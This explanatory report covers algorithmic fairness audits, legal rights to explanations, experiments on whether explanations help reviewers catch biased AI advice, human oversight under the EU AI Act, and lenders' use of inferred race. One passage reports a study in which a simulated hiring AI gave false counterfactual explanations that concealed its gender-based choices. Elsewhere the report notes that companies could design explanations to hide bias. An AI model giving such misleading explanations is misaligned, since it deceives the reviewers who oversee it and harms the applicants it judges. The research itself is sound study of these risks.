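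An auditor who can only query a model can't learn what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. That may require documents and interviews, and looking for a fairer model may require training data. Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much more access to give by treating the audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor tries to disprove the legal presumption. If the presumption is that the model is fair, an auditor with little access will rarely find enough evidence to disprove it, so limited access favours the company.

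Auditors can also leave the testing to the company. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between auditors who test the system themselves and auditors who check evidence the company has prepared. Testing the system directly protects better against rubber-stamping. Checking the company's evidence is more efficient for companies with their own audit teams, and auditors don't have to evaluate tests they ran themselves. Lam and colleagues, who are all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, base their procedures on this second approach.

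Their argument about independence is reasonable, but it assumes that the company's evidence is reliable. An explanation from the audited company can mislead, so auditors should be able to produce their own, which requires little access. With query access and a set of applicant records, they can run both the regression that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess describe and the test on common applicants. They also need proof that the tested model is the one in use, which they can get, for example, by rerunning a sample of past decisions and comparing the scores.

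Companies often object that access would expose trade secrets or personal data. One possible compromise is remote access, which Amsterdam arranged for its welfare model. Another is to give the sensitive material only to an authority or a court.

### When an explanation meets a trade secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, chose the second solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had already told the customer enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

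An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the customer still didn't get a proper explanation. The company had told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

A Vienna court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the answer.

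The Court of Justice ruled that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it is required even when the model is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

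If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

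The judgment gives people a better chance of understanding and contesting a refusal, but they can't tell from an individual explanation whether a model is biased against a group. The Taiwanese scorecard described earlier adds 2 points for being a woman, so it fails a woman with two late payments but passes a man with the same record. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with one fewer late payment, without telling her that a man with the same record would pass.

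An explanation that also varied her sex would expose the 2 extra points. It would not help if the model used a proxy instead, because she could not know that the feature was more common among women. Finding that out requires comparing many people's scores, which the applicant usually has no right to see. The data protection authority can demand all the personal data it needs for its work, so it is much better placed to make the comparison.

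## Do explanations help human reviewers notice discrimination?

A loan officer or recruiter who reviews an AI system's recommendations may see an explanation beside each one. If the explanation exposes discrimination, the reviewer can overrule the system before anyone is harmed. For this to work, reviewers have to both notice the unfairness and make fairer decisions. Experiments have found that people can do either without the other.

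Reviewers can also overrule correct recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A reviewer who distrusts a model and overrules it at random will accept less incorrect advice but reject more correct advice.

### The same advice with different explanations

For *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 members of the public online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, a judgement similar to those recruiters make when searching for candidates. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

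One group saw no explanations. The other two saw the words that had most influenced the recommendation, highlighted by LIME. One of these groups saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other saw words that predict gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models, but the researchers used only biographies on which both models agreed, so every group got the same recommendations and only the explanations differed.

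In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants rated the fairness of the AI's procedures at 3.5 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones. Those who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI. But the extra overrides did not improve accuracy, which was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant difference.

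The explanations did change how the mistakes were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men, a gap of 19 points. Gendered highlights cut this gap to about 10 points, while job-related highlights widened it.

A gap can narrow like this even if nobody's judgement improves. The AI called a woman a teacher in six of the biographies and was wrong in three. A participant who overruled all six would correct three mistakes and make three new ones. Accuracy would stay the same, but none of these women professors would be mistaken for a teacher. If the model were right more often, overruling all such predictions would lower accuracy.

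Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Participants who gave lower ratings made more good overrides and more bad ones. Because they rated the AI after the task, we can't tell from the experiment whether feeling that the AI was unfair caused them to overrule it.

Participants' ratings depended on which words they saw and were a poor indicator of the results. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive features. It is still reasonable to object to a model that uses the word "wife" to guess someone's job.

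### Bias through a trait or a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* tests whether people can recognise bias when they can't see the protected characteristic. In the experiment, 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers had added both features to real loan records.

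Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. After judging ten applicants, everyone learned that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, which fails the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table summarises the significant effects. Decisions count as "more equal" if the approval rate for women rose relative to that for men.

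| Comparison | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with no explanations | Noticed more unfairness, but decisions less equal | Noticed no more, and decisions less equal |
| After and before learning of the bias, without explanations | No change | No change |
| After and before learning of the bias and the correlation, without explanations | Not tested | Noticed more, but decisions no more equal |
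| After and before learning of the bias, with explanations | No change | Noticed more on one of two measures, and decisions more equal |
| After and before learning of the bias and the correlation, with explanations | Not tested | Noticed more, and decisions more equal |
| Explanations and disclosure with neither | Noticed more, but decisions no more equal | Noticed more, but decisions no more equal |

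When gender was visible, explanations helped participants recognise that the model was unfair, but participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who didn't. When the bias operated through the university a person attended, explanations also led participants to approve fewer women, and didn't help them notice the bias.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations gave them a reason to agree with the model. Some who saw that attending a women's college counted against an applicant wrote that she hadn't gone to a good college. One participant, even after learning of the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

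Disclosure mainly offset the harm done by explanations. It led people with explanations to approve more women, but their decisions ended up no fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosure. Every group received a disclosure for the second ten applicants, so practice could account for some of the change. However, people without explanations had just as much practice, and their decisions became no more equal.

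Explanations also appeared to make decisions more accurate. However, the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often than men, which meant that agreeing with a model biased against women counted as more accurate. The results offer one argument for human review, because participants made more equal decisions than the AI alone, whatever they were shown.

### Why one case reveals so little

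In each set of ten applicants, the AI approved three of the five men and two of the five women. A fair model that approved half of all applicants would favour men by at least this much in 38% of such samples, so participants could not have discovered the bias by counting approvals. A reviewer would need to tally decisions for about 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level.

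People who judge cases one at a time can miss even a blatant pattern. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. An AI gave advice on the middle 20 pairs, 14 of which contained a man and a woman. The AI recommended the man in all 14 to some participants and the woman in all 14 to others. If it had chosen at random, it would have favored the same gender all 14 times only about once in 8,000 attempts.

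When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the AI, only 8 of 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional, so others may have noticed one without mentioning it. But 51 participants offered theories about how the AI worked, such as that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. For pairs with a man and a woman, the explanation was false because the AI chose by gender. It still looked plausible because the rejected candidate had a lower score on the cited qualification. Participants could detect the deception only by comparing several of these pairs and noticing that the AI always favoured the same gender, whichever qualification the explanation cited.

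Explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, which was about 70% of the time when candidates had similar qualifications. They did seem to affect how participants judged the last 20 pairs of candidates, when they no longer had the AI. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked a reaction against the AI. This finding comes from only 130 participants, and replacing a preference for men with a preference for women would not make the decisions fair.

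By contrast, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the AI's advice had stopped. It is therefore unclear what reviewers learn from explanations over time.

### Showing reviewers the group pattern

One remedy is to tell reviewers directly how biased the model is. In Daish's parole experiment, a chart showed the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to it. The gap between the shares of Black and white candidates refused parole was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 19 when they had AI advice and 14 when they also had the chart.

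These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. These chance gaps could not cancel out because the study measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction. With n candidates from each group, a person who tossed a coin for every decision would have an average gap of (2n choose n) ÷ 4ⁿ. For four candidates per group, that is 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%.

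| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap in the study | Expected gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The numbers are so close that the unequal numbers of decisions could explain the whole improvement. Daish ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that this difference would not matter, but this calculation suggests that it did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. It did lower the system's usability score, from 73 to 65 out of 100.

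A reviewer with an accurate figure for the bias against a group still has to decide which recommendations to change. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 women, and an unbiased model would refuse only 40 of those 60. The reviewer knows that bias caused 20 of the refusals, but overruling all 60 would also approve the 40 women whom an unbiased model would refuse.

### What a reviewer can verify

An explanation of each decision might help to identify those 20 women. Suppose the bank's model adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. Two women receive these explanations:

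| Feature | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +3 | +1 |
| Debt | −2 | −3 |
| Being a woman | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −1 (refused) | −4 (refused) |
| Total without gender | +1 (approved) | −2 (refused) |

A loan officer can see that gender changed the result for the first applicant but not for the second. Some participants in the loan experiment reasoned this way, noting that an applicant had too many points against her even if they ignored gender. Others counted all the negatives, including gender.

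This check works only if the explanation is accurate and the officer recognises the biased feature. If the points were for attending a women's college, the officer would need to know that attendance was a proxy for gender. The bank could instead remove those points from the model itself, but a deployer that bought the model may be unable to do so. A reviewer may then be the only safeguard available.

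*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people verify the AI's answer. In its clearest example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out, and a person can either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can quickly trace it to see whether it hits a wall. A blocked path doesn't prove that there is no way out, but it shows that the person shouldn't rely on that answer.

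Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern supports their theory that explanations help when they allow verification, but doesn't test it independently.

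Explanations did not help in tasks such as lending and predicting reoffending. A reviewer can't use a list of influential features to confirm that a borrower will default, because it hasn't happened yet. But the list can expose a factual error. If it includes a missed payment in March, the loan officer can check whether the bank received that payment. Decisions based on a fixed rule, such as an income limit for a benefit, are also easier to check than those based on a prediction.

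### When explanations reduce overreliance

Some explanations do make people more critical of AI advice. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature-importance scores. This comparison doesn't show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

Results across studies are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Interventions to improve this, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers. A European Commission experiment on human review can't isolate the effect of explanations either, because participants saw them with both AI systems.

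Language models can write explanations that are easier to read than a list of weights, and these sometimes help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance, although few people inspected the sources. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. The analyses had a net positive effect for every model, but some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Some said they had focused on a detail the analysis emphasised or on a bad outcome it made vivid.

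These results concern accuracy, which can improve without reducing discrimination. If an explanation helps reviewers correct ten wrongful refusals of men and ten of women, both groups benefit but the gap between them stays the same. A recruiter may also find no sign of discrimination in a language model's stated reasons, as the CV-screening tests described earlier showed.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. People overrelied on advice less when checking it was more worthwhile, or when interventions encouraged them to think harder, though they liked these interventions less. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose an explanation tool for reviewers.

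### Reviewers who would rather not know

Experiments usually show participants the explanation, but a busy loan officer may be free to ignore it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people want explanations when real money is at stake. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. They had to approve one or both of two loans, according to the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). Some received a bonus that depended on repayment, while others' pay did not depend on it.

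Participants in Chan's experiment were more likely to overrule the AI's most profitable recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the predictions and avoid the explanations. This tendency weakened when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. That suggests people were avoiding evidence of discrimination, since the effort of reading an explanation would have put them off in every version.

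In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have made their decisions more accurate. A lender that pays its loan officers according to repayment and makes explanations optional should therefore expect many officers not to look at them.

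## Does human review protect the gains from a debiased system?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include most of those used in hiring and consumer credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so human reviewers are expected to catch bias that debiasing misses.

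According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties. They now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

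Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although reviewers probably have others. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the deployer has to choose competent reviewers. But the bias also has organisational causes, which the provider doesn't control. The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that a loan officer relied too much on a model, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown.

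### Two ways to lose the gains

Reviewers can fail by following biased advice, which leaves the system's remaining bias uncorrected, or by overriding fair advice, which puts back bias that the developers removed.

Suppose a debiased model recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for interview. Recruiters then reverse ten recommendations in each group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the model | 50 | 50 |
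| Rejected by the model, but interviewed | 8 | 2 |
| Recommended by the model, but not interviewed | 2 | 8 |
| Interviewed | 56 | 44 |

The recruiters agreed with the model 90% of the time and overrode it equally often for men and women, but still created a 12-point gap.

Training that warns recruiters against trusting the AI may help them catch biased advice. But if the advice is fair and the recruiters are biased, the training gives them another reason to follow their own preferences instead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers only the risk of trusting the AI too much.

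### The European Commission's experiment

The Commission's research centre tested both failures in an experiment with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. In the other, they borrowed 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

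The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30% on each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which cut their accuracy from about 0.92 to 0.85. Predicting that no applicant would reach the top 30% would have given an accuracy of 0.70, so the fair models lost about a third of the generic models' improvement over that baseline.

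The label "fair" overstates how well these models were debiased. The researchers first tried the debiasing methods in AI Fairness 360, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they dropped the two features instead. That leaves any proxies in place, and income may well be a proxy for gender.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 to decide without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic AI. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic, such as a double plus for being male. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

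| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Despite the warning, participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. The fair AI still reduced gender bias, because gender carried no weight in its advice. The generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men. In this experiment, changing the model did more for gender equality than asking professionals to watch for discrimination.

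However, neither model had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This limited both the harm from the generic AI and the benefit from the fair one. Participants with AI earned no more than those without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

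Before choosing, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit these preferences, but the data support a milder version of this claim. Preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair AI neither stopped people from acting on their biases nor amplified those biases. Some researchers had worried that an unbiased prediction could amplify bias by giving biased reviewers a baseline that lets them discriminate more precisely.

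### Small payments and the same applicants

Participants had little at stake, since none of them risked a bad hire, a complaint or a lawsuit. Human resources professionals earned an average of €6.00, based on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. Bankers earned €4.40, based on what one of their borrowers had repaid.

The researchers acknowledge that the models may also be less accurate on new people than they seemed. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and checks it on the rest, but kept no separate test set. The professionals also chose among the same 528 applicants whose data had trained the models, which may have made following the AI look more profitable than it would be with new applicants.

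The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it compares fair and generic advice under human review but doesn't measure how that review changes the effect of debiasing.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described pressures that the experiment had left out. They saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and more feedback on whether their decisions were right. Management at a real bank could therefore make oversight better or worse than it was in the experiment.

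### Recruiters who corrected the AI

At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters made the AI's lists more balanced between men and women. Kaya and Bogers measured the gender balance at each stage for the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list. They expressed it as a ratio, where 1 again means parity.

| Candidates on the AI's list | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| All 100 recommended | 0.659 |
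| Top-ranked | 0.710 |
| Viewed by the recruiter | 0.650 |
| Clicked on for more detail | 0.743 |
| Contacted | 0.791 |

This is better evidence for human review than comparing recruiters who checked the list with those who skipped it. Every row covers the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies can't explain the improvement. But recruiters may have checked the list mainly when they expected to find good candidates, so the result might differ if an employer made them check every list.

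The ratio compares the people selected with everyone whose CV is available, whether or not they suit the job. Suppose the database contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a recruiter needs 20 electricians. If 80% of the electricians are men, a recruiter who picks among them at random will contact about 16 men and 4 women, for a ratio of 0.25. The ratio can therefore be low without discrimination, and it can rise without recruiters treating qualified women more fairly.

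Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing contacted candidates with others in the same field. Women were under-represented in 74 of 87 job categories, with ratios of 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where most CVs belong to women. These figures cover everyone recruiters contacted, so they don't show how much review improved the AI's lists within each field.

Review probably worked better at Jobindex than in the Commission's experiment partly because Jobindex's search results hide names, photos and gender. Recruiters who can't see a candidate's gender have less opportunity to add their own bias. Jobindex's AI had learned from recruiters' past work, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it picked up bias from the years when recruiters could see those details. The Commission's experiment showed gender and nationality beside every applicant.

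Time may matter too. Jobindex recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23, and the ratio generally rose as they looked more closely. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation. Balance didn't seem to reduce quality, as vacancies with more balanced selections received very slightly more positive replies from candidates.

Jobindex hadn't debiased its AI, so the study shows that reviewers can improve a biased list but doesn't show whether they would preserve a fair one. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues that comes closer to testing this, because people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where people strongly preferred one gender.

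### When candidates are equally good

Reviewers can follow an AI much more closely than they did in the Commission's experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The candidates were all men with similar qualifications, and their names and memberships of student and community groups signalled their race.

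The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. In the moderate version, it favoured either white candidates or the other group, at about the rate real language models had favoured white candidates in a similar task. In the severe version, it recommended only candidates from one group.

Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whichever group that was. HR Dive reported that when the bias was severe, their decisions were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor.

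In this experiment, replacing biased advice with neutral advice made the final decisions more equal, and human review didn't undo the improvement. But participants had shown no overall racial preference without AI, so they had little bias to add. We can't tell from this experiment what reviewers with a strong preference would do with neutral advice.

The similar CVs probably explain why participants followed the AI so closely. If five people look equally suitable, a recommendation can break the tie, and accepting it seems harmless. In the Commission's experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants had other grounds for choosing between them. An employer can't assume that reviewers will catch bias when candidates are closely matched, and in those cases bias may decide who gets an interview.

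Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening candidates. This timed sorting task measures how readily people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Taking the test led participants to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often, a modest effect compared with the influence of the AI.

### Judges and risk scores

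Experiments with small payments may not predict how people act when the consequences are serious. US judges have used risk scores for years in decisions about bail and sentencing. The courts hadn't debiased these scores the way a bank might debias a credit model, but their records show what happens when officials are free to override the scores.

Kentucky judges learned whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Just before then, 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them, according to *Who decides* (McKay, 2025).

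*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50% for cases near the cutoff, although the risk scores hadn't changed. Albright suggests that it made judges more willing to be lenient because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed another crime.

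Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges. Those who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same score, and both waive money bail for 30% of them. The first judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black. If the first judge follows the recommendation and raises the rate to 50%, while the second changes nothing, 46% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants will avoid money bail. This 12-point gap appears even though neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

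Individual judges may also have contributed to the gap. The Intercept (2020) describes a study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who has studied the Kentucky reform, told the outlet that judges treated the same label as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. The two explanations call for different remedies. A court could detect the second by comparing each judge's overrides by race, but it could detect the first only by comparing judges with one another.

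Judges also ignored much of the advice. If they had always followed it, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. (This measure includes people who paid bail and went home, so it isn't directly comparable with Albright's.)

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that judges in Virginia at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but relied on it less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that race predicted departures from the tool's advice, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of reoffending, so a departure isn't necessarily a mistake, but a racial pattern among people with the same score needs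 an explanation.

Other studies found little effect in either direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it, either overall or by race or gender. A review of 21 articles also found little evidence that risk tools affected racial disparities, though few of the studies were high-quality.

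Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 judges who could override an algorithm, a minority of whom made better decisions than it did. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, though such an address did little to predict misconduct. Banning overrides would therefore lose some useful judgement, and an organisation would do better to find out which overrides help.

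### Rules, monitoring and feedback

The Commission's researchers recommend clearer rules on overrides, but they didn't test any. A bank could let loan officers override a model only when they have relevant facts that it lacks, such as a new job or an error in the credit file, and require them to record the reason. This would provide the guidance that participants asked for in the interviews, but officers could still look harder for helpful facts about applicants they like.

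Rules also don't help if reviewers can't act on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

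Monitoring can detect both failures if the organisation compares the model's recommendations with the final decisions for each group. In the interview example, the model's gap is zero and the final gap is 12 points, so the recruiters must have added it. If the model already had a 12-point gap and the final gap was the same, they would have failed to correct it. The override rate alone reveals neither failure. The EDPS report mentions that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good or that officers had stopped thinking for themselves.

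Opposite biases in different offices can also cancel out and make the overall result look fair, so the organisation should break the figures down by office. But it can't judge individual reviewers on a handful of overrides, which can easily show a gap by chance.

Feedback on lending decisions is hard to provide because a bank can't know which refused applicants would have repaid. A loan officer may hear only about defaults and become too cautious. The bank can still show officers how their overrides affected each group, without waiting years for loans to mature. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

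According to the EDPS, airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank could similarly mix pairs of invented applications that differ only in sex in with real ones, some with deliberately biased advice and some with fair advice. Unlike with real applications, the right answer would be known, because both applicants in a pair should get the same result.

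Institutions can also check the reviewers. The EDPS suggests having a second person decide without seeing the first decision, and having outsiders audit how much reviewers depend on the system. A second reviewer may catch the first reviewer's personal prejudice, but is less likely to challenge a preference that the whole company shares. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but managers set targets that rewarded them for volume. More reviewers under the same targets would probably have approved the same notices.

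The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers may be biased or have the wrong incentives. The proposal includes fixed terms for people in supervisory roles, a right to challenge decisions in court, and published tests of how well the oversight works.

Monitoring final outcomes should come first among these remedies, because without it an organisation can't tell whether its rules, feedback or second reviewers are working. But monitoring requires knowing each applicant's group, so an employer that hides gender from its recruiters still needs someone to have that information.

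## May developers use the sensitive data that debiasing needs?

Many organisations never collect the group data they need to check their decisions for bias. Privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data because anyone who holds it can misuse or leak it. Equality law restricts its use because lenders and employers once used it openly to turn people away. Both protect minorities, but they can also stop a bank from finding out that its model treats minorities badly.

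### Testing, training and deciding

A bank can use data on sex in three ways:

- In testing, it compares approvals, prices or errors for women and men. The model never receives the data.
- In training, it uses the data to steer the model, for example through a fairness term. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex, so a man and a woman with identical files get the same score.
- In the decision, it gives the model each applicant's sex or sets a separate cutoff for each sex. A man and a woman with identical files can then get different answers.

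US law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Using sex in the decision is the clearest example, even if a bank does so to help women. The law is less settled on using sex to train a model, so some lenders have avoided joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing. Using it to test a model carries the least risk because testing changes nobody's result.

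A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that the lender intended to discriminate. In a traditional claim, an applicant first shows that a specific neutral practice, such as a minimum loan size, harms one group disproportionately. The lender must then justify the practice. Courts have accepted only a link to creditworthiness as a justification in lending, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Even a justified practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender equally well.

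A lender needs group data to find out whether its model has a disparate impact, but using the same data to fix the problem may be disparate treatment.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Outside mortgage lending, US law generally forbids lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics. Lenders and regulators often estimate race instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts for where the applicant lives.

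Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Taking the neighbourhood into account raises the odds that the applicant is Black from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. First names provide a similar estimate of gender.

Wrong guesses about group membership tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people in each inferred group belong to the other one, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the bank will measure rates of 75% and 65%. The 20-point gap will look like 10 points. A rough estimate may still be better than none. Missing demographic data are also a problem in New York's hiring audits.

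Inferred data are much less useful for individual decisions. If a bank treats everyone with a 75% probability of being Black as Black, it will be wrong about one in four of them.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues used inferred demographics to audit a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Their main data were 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, along with every feature the platform's risk model used, none of which was race or gender. The audit gave a borrower with a 75% probability of being Black a weight of 0.75 in its results for Black borrowers.

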